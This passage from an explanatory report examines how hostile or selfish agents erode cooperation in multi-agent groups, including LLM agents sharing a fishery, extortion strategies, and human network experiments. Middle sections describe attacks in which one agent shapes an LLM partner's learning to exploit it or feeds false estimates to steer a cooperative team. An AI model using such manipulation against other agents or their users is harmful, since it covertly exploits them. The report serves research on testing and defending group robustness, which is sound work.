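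Weak baselines are common in this game. Piatti and colleagues found that smaller models usually exhaust the resource even without a hostile agent, and *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* later reproduced their results on model size. None of the models in the table is close to the current frontier, so the survival times are weak evidence of how today's strongest models would do. The GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini groups provide the useful evidence, because they cooperated reliably until one member stopped.

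### One heavy harvester can empty the lake

The fishery can collapse just as fast if the other three agents never change their behaviour, so the collapse in those groups doesn't show that the uncooperative agent made the others less cooperative.

In the GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini baselines, each agent collected 120 units over 12 rounds, an average of 10 per round. Suppose three residents keep taking 10 each regardless of what happens. The stock returns to 100 every round as long as the total catch is no more than 50, so the fourth agent can take 20 per round without depleting it. If the fourth agent tries to take 40 per round, the group removes 70 units in the first round, and the remaining 30 double to 60. In the second round the agents try to take 70 again and empty the lake.

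| Fourth agent's catch per round | Stock at the start of each round | Lake empty in |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100, 100, 100, … | never |
| 21 | 100, 98, 94, 86, 70, 38 | round 6 |
| 25 | 100, 90, 70, 30 | round 4 |
| 40 | 100, 60 | round 2 |

If the total catch exceeds 50 by e units every round, the stock after t rounds is

100 − 2e(2ᵗ − 1),

until it runs out. The shortfall roughly doubles each round because missing fish do not breed, so even one unit too many is fatal within six rounds.

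The GPT-5-mini groups lasted 6.0 rounds on average and the GPT-4.1-mini groups 5.2. Both averages are within the range that unchanging residents would produce, so the hostile agents could have caused all of the damage directly, without eroding the residents' norms.

The shortest runs are harder to explain this way. Some behaviours caused a collapse within about one round. If the three residents took 10 units each, the fourth agent would have had to take at least 68 at once, but the sample greedy plan takes only 25 a round. Either some agents took far more than 25, or the residents overfished too. Only a record of each agent's catches would show which.

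The overuse rate is not conclusive either, because it can rise without any change in the residents' behavior. The sustainable harvest falls with the stock. When the lake holds 100 tons, the group can take 50, or 12.5 for each of the four agents. When it holds 70, the equal share is 8.75. If overuse means taking more than an equal share, residents who still take 10 are now overusing the lake. In the example where the fourth agent takes 25, the group makes 16 harvests before the lake is empty. Ten of them count as overuse, but the hostile agent made only 4 of those.

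To find out whether norms eroded, the experimenter can repeat the same hostile harvests against scripted residents that always take 10. If the real residents' catches rise above 10, or their lake dies sooner than the scripted residents' lake, their response has made the damage worse. Residents could also limit the damage by taking less. If each cuts its catch to 8 when the hostile agent takes 25, the total is 49 and the stock stays at 100 indefinitely.

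That rescue would score perfectly on some measures, because the fishery would survive all 12 rounds and the residents' catches would be equal, even though the hostile agent would take three times as much as anyone else. The problem would show only in the residents' own return, which would fall from 10 to 8 a round. An agent designed to profit over a long period would gain more from this outcome than from a collapse, so an experimenter who tests only agents that destroy the resource will miss exploitation that keeps it going.

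### Extortion

A player can enforce an unequal split without making any threats. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed how to do it through moves alone when two players meet repeatedly. An extortion strategy enforces the relation

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P), with χ > 1,

where s_X is the extortioner's average payoff per round, s_Y is the partner's, and P is the payoff for mutual defection. Whatever the partner does, the extortioner gains χ times as much over mutual defection as the partner gains.

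A simple rule achieves this with the payoffs used earlier (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). The extortioner cooperates with 60% probability if its partner cooperated in the last round, and defects if its partner defected. This gives χ = 3.

| Partner's behaviour | Extortioner's average payoff | Partner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.2 | 1.4 |
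| Always cooperates | 3.4 | 1.8 |

The partner's payoff rises with its own cooperation, so a learner that follows its own reward will learn to cooperate fully. It then earns 0.8 more than it would from mutual defection, and the extortioner earns 2.4 more. Press and Dyson conclude that giving in is the best response for a player that adapts to improve its own score. A partner that cares about the split can refuse to cooperate, which limits the extortioner to a payoff of 1 but leaves the partner with 1 as well.

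Suppose a resident used to earning 3 a round from mutual cooperation meets this extortioner. Its payoff falls to 1.8 if it keeps cooperating and to 1 if it retaliates by always defecting. Counting the resident's cooperative moves would miss the loss in the first case, so the experimenter should compare the two players' payoffs as well as measure how often the resident cooperates.

Extortion does badly against itself, because two players using this rule end up defecting on each other and earn 1 each. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that strategies of this family are unstable under evolution, since opposing strategies evolve to counter any advantage they have. This is a good reason to doubt that extortion would spread through a population by copying. But a planted agent can do harm for as long as it stays in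 the group, even if no other agent copies it.

### Opponent shaping

The extortion rule above is fixed in advance and depends only on the partner's last move. In *opponent shaping*, by contrast, an agent learns how its own behaviour changes what its partner learns. Here is how one version works:

1. The shaper plays an episode of many rounds with an ordinary learner.
2. After the episode, the learner adjusts its policy to earn more. It treats the shaper as a fixed part of the environment.
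3. The shaper keeps its own policy for now but remembers earlier episodes, so it can respond to how the learner's behaviour has changed.
4. After several episodes, the shaper adjusts its policy to increase its total reward over all of them, J₁ + J₂ + … + J_E, where Jₑ is its reward in episode e. It then starts again with a new learner.

Because the sum includes later episodes, the shaper may accept a lower reward now to make the learner easier to exploit later. It needs many practice runs with learners of the same type, but it does not need to see the learner's internal parameters.

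*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) trained shapers of this kind with reinforcement learners as partners. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted the method to language models. It used Gemma 2 2B, a small model, and trained it further during the experiment, so the partner's weights changed. The shaper received the last pair of moves and a running count of past outcomes as text.

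The table compares each shaper and its partner with two ordinary learners that trained together. Scores use different scales in different games, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Game | Shaper | Partner | Two ordinary learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, language models | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1.00 each |
| Stag Hunt, language models | 3.96 | 3.96 | 1.30 each |
| Prisoner's dilemma, reinforcement learners | −0.1 | −2.8 | −2.0 each |
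| CoinGame, reinforcement learners | 4.63 | −3.35 | 0.47 and 0.26 |
| Gridworld prisoner's dilemma, reinforcement learners | 22.44 | 21.49 | 5.56 each |

In the language-model prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while, which kept the partner cooperating. Finally, it reduced its cooperation slowly until it was exploiting the partner in almost every round. The partner ended with a payoff of 0.10 per round, though it could have secured at least 1 by always defecting.

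This is worse for the partner than extortion, under which it never earns less than it would from mutual defection. Garcia Segura and colleagues got similar results whether the partner initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past moves did not produce the effect, so the shaper's advantage did not come merely from having more information.

These experiments used one small model, two players and one-word moves, with no conversation. They show that a language model is vulnerable to shaping while its weights are being trained, but not that the same attack works on a larger model whose weights stay fixed and which learns only through notes. In a group of ten, the shaper would also have less influence over what each resident learns, because residents would learn from one another too.

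### When the partner gains too

In the Stag Hunt, shaping tripled both players' rewards. Without a shaper, 90% of runs settled on the safe but poor outcome in which both hunt hare. The shaper does best when both hunt stag, so it guided its partner to that outcome.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that it earned most from mutual cooperation. Its partner still had the usual incentive to defect, yet both players cooperated and the partner's reward rose from 1.00 to 2.86. The change in the shaper's payoffs explains why the same method produced cooperation here and near-total exploitation in the other experiment.

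The gridworld result is more surprising. The shaper had an ordinary selfish reward in a prisoner's dilemma, yet its partner did far better than usual. Players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins before they meet, and their coins determine how they play. Khan and colleagues found that the shaper picked up almost all the coins early on, especially the "defect" coins. Its partner was left with "cooperate" coins, earned some reward by playing with them, and learned to collect more of them. The two then cooperated much more often than two ordinary learners did.

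In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained shaping agents that remembered many episodes and took account of others' learning. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these agents extorted ordinary learners. In a two-player version of Cleanup, they got ordinary learners to do more of the cleaning and to fire at the shaping agents less often. The river was cleaner and there were more apples, so the ordinary learners earned more than they did against agents trained with earlier shaping methods, even though they did an unfair share of the work.

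Shaping can therefore benefit the partner when the shaper profits from cooperation that would not otherwise happen. But most of the comparisons above start with little cooperation for a shaper to destroy. Residents that already cooperate have more to lose. In the extortion example, they would earn 1.8 a round, which is more than they would get from mutual defection but much less than the 3 they would earn from one another.

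### Testing with a shaper

A shaper can look harmless at first. In the prisoner's dilemma that Meulemans and colleagues studied, the learning-aware agent first led its partner to defect less and exploited it only towards the end of the series of episodes. An experimenter who stopped halfway might have concluded that the agent simply made its partner more cooperative. The test should therefore last at least as long as the series over which the shaper learned to maximise its reward.

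A skilled agent can also look like a manipulative one. In CoinGame, players gain by picking up coins of any colour, but taking a coin of the other player's colour lowers that player's score by more than the taker gains. Khan and colleagues found that an experienced agent could reach every coin before a beginner, which left the beginner with nothing to learn from. To check for this, they trained new learners against an experienced but ordinary agent. That agent scored 0.70 and its partners −0.3, while the shaper scored 4.63 and its partners −3.35, so experience alone did not explain the result. Any test with an adaptive exploiter needs a similar control.

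A shaper tries to influence how other agents learn, but it can still exploit residents whose learning has been frozen. Khan and colleagues ran a prisoner's dilemma in which the partner stopped learning after two episodes. The shaper detected the change and switched to whatever scored highest against the partner's final policy, defecting if the partner had frozen as a cooperator. It scored −0.8 a round and the partner −2.0, while a shaper without memory of earlier episodes scored −1.25 and its partner −1.75.

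Adding a second shaper may not double the harm. When Meulemans and colleagues trained learning-aware agents to extort ordinary learners and then had them play each other, the agents shifted from extortion to cooperation. Learning-aware agents also came to cooperate with one another when trained in a pool that included ordinary learners, but they kept defecting against each other when the pool had only learning-aware agents. The experimenter should therefore test one shaper before testing several, and record what the shapers do to each other as well as to the residents.

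### Misleading a team

If the residents learn from what a hostile agent tells them, it may not need to exploit anyone's self-interest. In some cooperative systems, each agent sees only its own reward but tries to maximise the team's average reward. The agents estimate how good a situation is for the team by repeatedly exchanging estimates and averaging them. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, showed that one agent can use this exchange to make all the others adopt policies that serve the attacker's objective.

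The arithmetic resembles that of the matching residents in the public goods game. Suppose ten agents each hold a number and, at every exchange, nine of them replace theirs with the average of all ten. The tenth, a stubborn agent, always reports the same value v. Each exchange closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the other nine and v. After ten exchanges 35% of the gap is left, and after 44 exchanges less than 1%. The nine agree with one another throughout, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

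Real learners also have evidence of their own. Suppose each resident's new estimate gives a weight of β to its own evidence, which points to the correct value u, and a weight of 1 − β to the average of all n agents' estimates. The residents then settle at

x = [(1 − β)v + nβu] / [1 + (n − 1)β].

With ten agents, the stubborn agent's value has a weight of 47% in the final estimate when β = 0.1 and 91% when β = 0.01. Learning rates often shrink during training, so the stubborn agent can gain influence as the residents give less weight to new evidence. If the false estimate makes actions that serve the attacker look good for the team, residents will choose those actions while trying to help one another. One remedy is to discard the most extreme reports before averaging.

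An attacker can also mislead a team without sending it any estimates. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a single hostile team member to influence the others through its actions alone. The attacker did not need to know the other agents' internal parameters. It learned to act in ways that strongly affected what its teammates did next and pushed each of them towards actions that were bad for the team as a whole. Li and colleagues demonstrated the attack in simulated battles, in simulated robot control and on a swarm of physical robots.

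Both attacks targeted teams with a common goal, in which no resident could gain by defecting. They show that one agent can mislead cooperative agents, but not that it can make conditional cooperators withdraw or lead selfish learners to defect. If performance drops because residents have been misled, they need better information, and punishing them would not help. A population in a social dilemma can be vulnerable to both false information and defection if its members share what they learn, so a test of it should include a hostile agent that sends false estimates as well as one that defects.

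## How many hostile agents it takes

One defector can end cooperation in some games, while in others a few cooperators still have reason to cooperate when most of their partners always defect. The number of defectors needed to end cooperation depends on whether residents can direct their response at the defectors, how residents change their behaviour, and what they know about one another.

### Pairs that meet repeatedly

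When the same two agents meet many times, a resident can play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's last move. A fixed defector can exploit it only once. Take the payoffs used earlier, but raise the temptation T to 5, so that R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Over ten rounds, the row player earns these totals:

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
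|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

If a share p of partners play tit-for-tat, a tit-for-tat player averages 9 + 21p and a defector averages 10 + 4p. Tit-for-tat does better when p is above 1/17, or about 6%. With n rounds the threshold is 1/(2n − 3), which is 1/3 for three rounds and 1 for two. In a two-round game, tit-for-tat therefore never does better than constant defection, even when every partner plays it.

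The threshold falls quickly because a tit-for-tat player loses only 1 point by cooperating once with a defector, however long the game lasts, while its gain from a reciprocating partner grows every round. In a group of ten with eight fixed defectors, each of the two tit-for-tat players earns 102 points from its nine partners. It would earn only 94 by switching to defection, so it has no reason to switch. In a group of ten reciprocators, it would earn 270. Reciprocators can therefore lose most of their earnings long before the group reaches the threshold where cooperating stops being worthwhile.

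The calculation also compares only two strategies. An agent that knows which round is the last can play tit-for-tat for nine rounds and then defect, which earns 32 points against a tit-for-tat player instead of 30. Mistakes also lower scores, because after one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting on each other and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

### Why a shared good is more fragile

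Tit-for-tat has no exact equivalent in a public goods game, because a resident who withholds a contribution to punish a defector also hurts everyone else. The nearest equivalent is a rule such as "contribute if at least m of the others contributed last round".

Suppose all residents follow this rule in the ten-player game from the first section, where each player has 10 tokens and the pot triples. If m = 9, a single defector makes every resident stop contributing after one round. If m = 8, the group tolerates one defector, who earns 37 tokens a round while the residents earn 27, but a second defector ends all contributions. If m = 5, the group tolerates up to four defectors, but with four, residents earn 18 tokens a round and defectors earn 28.

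A more tolerant rule therefore lets the group's cooperation survive more defectors, but it also lets those defectors steadily benefit from others' contributions. Matching the average contribution, as in the earlier example, keeps contributions from stopping suddenly, but they still decline. Residents who interact in repeated pairs do not face this tradeoff between tolerance and exploitation.

### Agents that never change

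These thresholds assume that residents choose the action with the highest payoff, but in many models agents copy one another instead. Agents that never change their behavior then have disproportionate influence, because others can copy them but they copy nobody.

Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, worked out how many steadfast cooperators it takes to make everyone else cooperate. His population is infinite, and everyone plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with everyone else. Payoffs are R = 1, T > 1 and S = P = 0. At each update, a randomly chosen ordinary agent copies another agent, picked with probability proportional to its fitness, 1 − w + w × payoff. The number w, between 0 and 1, sets how much payoffs matter. If there are y steadfast cooperators for each ordinary agent, all the ordinary agents end up cooperating when

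T ≤ 1 + y/w.

When only a few defectors remain in a cooperating population, each has fitness 1 − w + wT and each cooperator has fitness 1. The defectors' fitness advantage of w(T − 1) makes them more likely to be copied. But defectors can copy both ordinary and steadfast cooperators, 1 + y in all, while only ordinary cooperators can copy defectors. Defection dies out if y is larger than w(T − 1). With T = 1.5 and w = 0.1, five steadfast cooperators per hundred ordinary agents are enough, but with w = 1 it takes fifty.

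Without steadfast cooperators, copying leads to full defection in this game, so adding fixed defectors doesn't change the outcome. They can tip a population into defection only in a game where cooperation can sustain itself, such as the Stag Hunt, or the ten-round game above if agents choose between tit-for-tat and constant defection.

Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, studied such games with a different copying rule. An agent with payoff π_X copies another with payoff π_Y with probability

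1 / (1 + exp(−β(π_Y − π_X))).

When β is 1, an agent has a 55% chance of copying a neighbour who earns 0.2 more, and this rises to 88% when β is 10.

In one of Cardillo and Masuda's Stag Hunts, cooperating pays better once more than half the population cooperates. With β = 1, about 8 steadfast cooperators per hundred ordinary agents were enough to make full cooperation the only possible outcome. With β = 10 it took about 40, and with β = 100 they saw no such tipping point.

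They did not model fixed defectors, but the equations for this particular game stay the same if cooperation and defection swap places. About 8 fixed defectors per hundred residents would therefore end cooperation among agents that copy others with little regard for payoffs, even though no higher payoff tempts them to defect. It would take about 40 per hundred among agents that give payoffs more weight, and residents that always copied the better earner would keep cooperating until fixed defectors made up half of the whole population.

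These numbers do not carry over to other settings. Under replicator dynamics, another standard model of imitation, Cardillo and Masuda found a tipping point at about 30 steadfast cooperators per hundred in every game they studied, whatever the strength of selection. In the prisoner's dilemma with the copying rule above, they found no tipping point when everyone met everyone, but in a network where a few agents have very many links, cooperation rose clearly once steadfast cooperators passed about 25%.

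### When steadfast cooperators reduce cooperation

In the hawk-dove game, also called chicken or the snowdrift game, the worst outcome is for both players to defect. Two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift would each like the other to shovel, but each would rather shovel than stay stuck. Each player's best move is therefore the opposite of the partner's. Masuda used the payoffs R = 1, T = 1.5, S = 0.5 and P = 0, for which cooperating and defecting give the same average payoff when half the population cooperates.

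Suppose 50 of 100 residents cooperate and 20 steadfast cooperators join them. If residents follow payoffs closely, cooperation returns to half of the population, which is now 60 of 120. The newcomers make up 20 of those 60, so only 40 residents still cooperate. Cardillo and Masuda found this decline when selection was strong, and describe it as defectors exploiting the steadfast cooperators. When selection was weak, cooperation rose instead.

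Fixed defectors have the opposite effect. If 20 of them join, all 60 cooperators must be residents, so more residents cooperate than before. The next table compares this with Masuda's copying rule at its strongest setting, w = 1.

| Added to 100 residents | Residents cooperating if they follow payoffs closely | Residents cooperating under Masuda's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 50% |
| 20 steadfast cooperators | 40% | 70% |
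| 20 fixed defectors | 60% | 40% |

Under Masuda's rule, payoffs influence whom an agent copies but don't determine it, so the number of agents setting an example matters more. Payoffs have only a mild effect even under his strongest selection, which is why he found that steadfast cooperators raised cooperation in the snowdrift game over a wide range of settings.

Residents who follow payoffs closely earn 0.75 per encounter in all three rows. The fixed defectors do these residents no lasting harm as long as they make up less than half of the population, because their defecting replaces defecting that residents would otherwise have done. Under Masuda's rule, the 20 defectors lower residents' average payoff from 0.75 to about 0.57. An experimenter who measures only cooperation could therefore overestimate or underestimate the harm in a hawk-dove test.

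### Defectors in a group that can opt out

Defectors may appear to have no effect only because there was no cooperation for them to destroy. In *Small Bots, Big Impact*, Sharma, Guo and colleagues (2023) added simple bots to a prisoner's dilemma in which agents could also decline to play. Declining gave both players a small, safe payoff. When everyone could meet everyone, bots that always defected made no difference to cooperation, but the ordinary agents stopped playing even without bots.

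Cooperation did survive without bots on a grid where each agent met only its four neighbours. Cooperators, defectors and agents who declined to play kept replacing one another in a cycle. Adding always-defecting bots could lower cooperation. So could adding always-cooperating bots, when ordinary agents paid close attention to payoffs. Bots that always declined to play helped cooperation most. When each site had a 40% chance of holding one, they isolated the defectors until the defectors died out. At 50%, they also isolated the cooperators, and cooperation fell.

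### Strangers who judge one another by their records

In a large market, an agent may never meet the same partner twice. Cooperation then depends on strangers punishing what an agent did to somebody else. Game theorists have designed several schemes for such punishment that work if every agent is rational. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, asked what happens to these schemes when a small share of agents are *committed*, meaning they follow a fixed strategy whether or not it benefits them.

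In a contagious equilibrium, each agent cooperates until a partner defects on it, then defects on everyone. Agents avoid defecting first because defection would eventually spread to the whole population. But if one agent always defects, the others can infer that defection has probably already started to spread. Even an agent that has met only cooperators then expects defection and has little reason to keep cooperating.

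Belief-free equilibria avoid this problem by balancing the probabilities of reward and punishment exactly, so that an agent earns the same from cooperating as from defecting, whatever it expects its partner to do. When some agents are committed, a partner that has often defected is more likely to defect again. This upsets the balance because in most prisoner's dilemmas the gain from defecting depends on what the partner does.

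The committed agents don't have to be hostile for this to happen. A few that cooperate at random half the time, regardless of their partner, would also make records informative.

If agents see only a sample of a partner's own past moves, the outcome depends on whether greed (T − R) or fear (P − S) is the larger motive for defecting.

If greed is larger, constant defection is the only stable outcome in Heller and Mohlin's main model, no matter how many past moves agents see. An agent gains most by defecting on partners with good records, because they are likely to cooperate. Partners then treat agents with bad records at least as well as anyone else, so an agent that always defects does better than the rest.

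If fear is the larger and agents see at least two past moves, cooperation can survive through essentially one pattern of behaviour. All agents cooperate with a partner whose sample shows no defections, only some defect if it shows one, and all defect if it shows two or more.

Some agents, but not all, must punish a single defection. If none did, an agent could defect occasionally at almost no risk, since two defections would rarely turn up in the same sample. If all did, defection would spread, because each defection turns up in k later samples on average, where k is the number of moves an agent sees, and would provoke another defection each time. The share of punishers must stay below 1/k, so that each defection provokes fewer than one more.

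In one of Heller and Mohlin's examples, agents see two past moves and the committed agents choose at random. With payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for a lone defector and −3 for a lone cooperator, one ordinary agent in six should punish a single defection. If 2% of the population is committed, ordinary agents then defect in only about 1% of their encounters.

With payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, greed (T − R) is 2 and fear (P − S) is 1. Because greed exceeds fear, cooperation cannot survive among strangers who see only one another's past moves, although it could withstand 94% defectors if the same pairs played repeatedly. With T = 4, greed equals fear, and cooperation is possible but not stable against small groups of agents who try a different strategy.

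Heller and Mohlin also changed what agents see of each past encounter. The table shows what their conditions imply for both sets of payoffs when agents see at least two encounters.

| What an agent sees of a partner's past encounter | When cooperation can survive | T = 4 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's move | Greed is less than fear | Borderline | No |
| Whether both players cooperated | T − R is less than half of R − S | Yes | No |
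| Both players' moves | T − R is less than half of R − S | Yes | No |
| The partner's move, but only if the other player cooperated | Always | Yes | Yes |

The last arrangement works because punishing a defector does not change the punisher's record. It leaves out information that the third arrangement includes, yet it supports cooperation in more games.

These results describe what patient agents would do in an infinite population once everyone's behaviour has settled, with the committed share close to zero. They do not show how quickly cooperation would decline in a population of learners. When agents may use more complicated strategies, such as responding to their own history, Heller and Mohlin can rule out full cooperation, but not partial cooperation, in the games where greed is larger. Still, anyone who relies on reputation among strangers should test it with a few agents that ignore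 it.

### Replacing a good convention with a bad one

Hostile agents can also harm a group in which nobody gains by defecting. A *convention* is a way of acting that each member prefers to follow as long as most others follow it. Suppose two agents each earn 3 if both use the good convention, 1 if both use the bad one, and 0 otherwise. If a share s of partners use the bad convention, an agent earns s on average by using it and 3(1 − s) by using the good one. An agent that knows s and picks the better option switches to the bad convention only when s is above 75%.

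A good convention may be less safe than that suggests, because few agents know what the whole population does. Suppose each resident remembers only its last few partners and chooses the action that would have done best against them. The number of permanent users needed for the bad convention to take over a large population then depends on how many partners each resident remembers.

| Partners each resident remembers | A resident switches when | Share of hostile agents needed |
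|---|---|---|
| 1 | That partner used the bad convention | Any share, however small |
| 2 | Both did | 50% |
| 3 | All three did | 67% |
| Everyone | More than 75% did | 75% |

With a memory of one, a resident that meets a hostile agent adopts the bad convention and passes it on to its next partner. Residents can convert one another back in the same way, but they can't convert the hostile agents, so the bad convention eventually takes over. With a memory of three, when 50% of agents are hostile, the residents' use of the bad convention levels off at about 24% of the time.

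Language-model agents often act on a short window of recent events, so any estimate of how many hostile agents they can withstand should account for their memory. The table assumes that they respond perfectly to what they remember. A model that prefers one convention for other reasons, such as because it uses a familiar word, could switch with fewer or more hostile agents than the table shows.

### Mixed populations of language models

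Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, put language-model agents in charge of a shared fishery. Each agent began with a selfish or an altruistic personal rule. A selfish rule might be, for example, to take as much as possible before others did, and an altruistic one to leave enough for future generations. The agents could punish one another, see how others fared, revise their own rules and vote on a common policy. Each group began entirely selfish, half selfish or entirely altruistic. A run ended when the fish ran out, when any agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

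In a lake where fish bred slowly, groups built on Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer if their members started out altruistic. Groups built on smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting rules. In a lake where fish bred quickly, the smaller models often lasted longer when they started out selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little to feed themselves.

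The choice of model mattered far more than the share of altruists. In the richer lake, the model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time and the share of altruists for 2%. In the poorer lake, the share of altruists had no consistent effect across models.

This is weak evidence that a group can absorb selfish members. Gupta and colleagues' selfish agents could change their minds, so they were not fixed defectors. Three mixtures with ten runs each are too few to locate a tipping point, and none of the models is current. Survival time also counts a group as failing whether it empties the lake or starves while the lake is full.

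Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested many more mixtures. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each write "collective" and "selfish" strategies and turn them into short programs. The programs then played 20-round games in groups of 4 to 256. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

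In the public goods game, welfare in groups built on Claude or GPT collapsed when the share of collective strategies fell to around 40%. In groups of four, these models' collective strategies were closest to the tolerant rule described earlier, contributing if at least one of the three others had. Gemini's collective strategies were closest to contributing only if all three had, yet groups of Gemini's selfish strategies still did well because those strategies often cooperated until the final round.

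In a game where the group avoids a disaster if at least half its members contribute, welfare was highest when about half the group was selfish. Contributions beyond half are wasted, and an all-collective group contributed more than that.

These tests fix the number of selfish strategies in advance, but Willis and colleagues also let the mixture change. They simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude and tended to copy users whose assistants earned more. After 2,000 generations, the results depended heavily on how many assistants played in each group. Welfare in the table runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

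| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Avoiding a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Tolerance therefore protects welfare while the number of selfish agents is fixed, but it may not stop them from multiplying. A selfish assistant in a tolerant group earns more than its neighbours, so users copy it until too few contributors remain.

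Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some of them happen to contain only collective strategies, and these groups earn enough to attract imitators. If half of all users are collective, about one in sixteen groups of four contains only collective strategies, while a group of 64 almost never does. But group size also changes the incentive to contribute. In their public goods game, each contributed unit doubles and the whole group shares it equally. A contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four but only 0.03 of a unit in a group of 64, and so loses almost twice as much in the larger group. Because group size changes both the mix of strategies and the incentive, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

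The small groups also do not show that selection favours collective strategies. Users occasionally switched attitude at random, and this alone would keep about half of them collective. The share of collective users ended above that level only for the shared resource, and only slightly.

### When the same learners reach opposite outcomes

Even without hostile agents, the make-up of a population can decide whether it ends in cooperation. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* studied 2,500 learners playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one another. Cooperating lowered the player's payoff by c = 0.5 and raised the partner's by b = 1. Each agent had one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and another after its partner defected, and it adjusted both in small steps to raise its own payoff.

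Agents ended up always defecting when they all learned at the same speed. When their speeds varied widely around the same average, they ended up playing generous tit-for-tat, which nearly always cooperates in response to cooperation and forgives about half of all defections.

Whether an agent gains by cooperating depends on how strongly its partners reciprocate. Suppose cooperating instead of defecting raises the probability that a partner cooperates by r. One more cooperative move then loses the agent c and gains it br on average, so cooperating more raises its payoff only if r is greater than c/b, which is one half here. Early in training, most partners reciprocate too little, so agents stop forgiving defections and become less likely to return cooperation. Fast learners soon defect almost always. Some slow learners are still returning cooperation when forgiveness disappears, and if there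 are enough of them, cooperating becomes worthwhile again.

By that point, the number of strong reciprocators left largely determined the outcome. The mixed population still reached cooperation when its agents were given equal and sufficiently low learning rates from then on, and the uniform population still failed to reach it when its agents were given varied rates.

Under the paper's condition, if every agent either plays tit-for-tat or always defects, and nobody forgives, all the learners move towards tit-for-tat when more than roughly a third of them already play it. Learners that change in small steps need far more reciprocating partners in such a long game than an agent that can switch strategies all at once, because a defector that becomes slightly more willing to return cooperation gains little from it at first.

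To test how each kind of population responded to disturbance, the experimenters ran 500 simulations of each, moving random members of a generous tit-for-tat population to other strategies. Populations with varied learning speeds always returned to a state in which every agent reliably reciprocated, while those with equal speeds never did. With equal speeds, the population failed to recover even if every agent became only slightly more forgiving, because agents do better by defecting against such forgiving partners.

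This result shows that two groups with the same learning rule and average speed can respond in opposite ways, so a test population should have the same spread of learning speeds as the real one. It does not show that the mixed population would survive fixed defectors, because the disturbed agents went on learning. Population size also matters. In populations of 1,000, the spread of speeds and the ratio of b to c almost completely determined whether cooperation emerged, but in populations of ten, the same settings often led to cooperation in some runs and defection in others.

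## When the group includes people

The thresholds in the previous section are derived from rules that the agents follow exactly. Because people don't, researchers have placed defectors in groups of people and observed the effects.

### Zero contributors in a network

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, ran online games among 24 players in a network, each with five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. They kept the rest and earned 0.4 points for every point that they or their neighbours contributed. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 24 points a round. If one player then contributes nothing, that player earns 30 and each neighbour earns 20, a direct loss of 4 points per neighbour.

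In 17 sessions, a computer secretly played four of the positions and contributed nothing in any round. In 13 others, it played the same four and always contributed all 10 points. Suri and Watts spaced these positions so that each of the 20 people had exactly one of them as a neighbour, or nearly so in one of the networks. People contributed less than in 23 all-human sessions when the computer gave nothing, and more when it gave everything. This is good evidence that defectors make other people less cooperative, because the experimenters decided where the defectors sat and what they did.

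Planted players had about the same effect in the tightest network as in the loosest, although Suri and Watts had expected the network's shape to matter. Their five networks ranged from four separate groups of six, in which all of a player's neighbours were also one another's neighbours, to a random network in which few were. Conditional cooperators in a tight cluster could have encouraged one another and so resisted a defector, or discouraged one another and made the damage worse, but neither happened on average. Links between two neighbours of a planted player did make their contributions more alike.

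That comparison is less certain than the main result. Each network shape had only two sessions with zero-contributors, except for one that had nine, and two sessions could easily miss a moderate difference. The sessions were also not fully independent, because the participants came from a panel of 152 people, some of whom played as many as 40 games. But Suri and Watts checked that experienced players gave about as much as new ones.

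In the sessions with full contributors, the 20 people together gave between 0.8 and 1.4 more points, depending on the network, for every extra point that the four planted players gave. In the separate groups of six, the figure was 1.04.

The matching rule from the first section predicts a much larger response. Suppose five people each give the average of what the other five players gave in the previous round, and the sixth player always gives 10. Each round closes a fifth of the gap between the five and the sixth. Over ten rounds, the five would together give about 2.8 extra points for each extra point from the sixth. Real people responded a little over a third as strongly. If they respond to defectors in the same proportion, the rule exaggerates how fast a single defector reduces giving in a human group.

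### Selfish members

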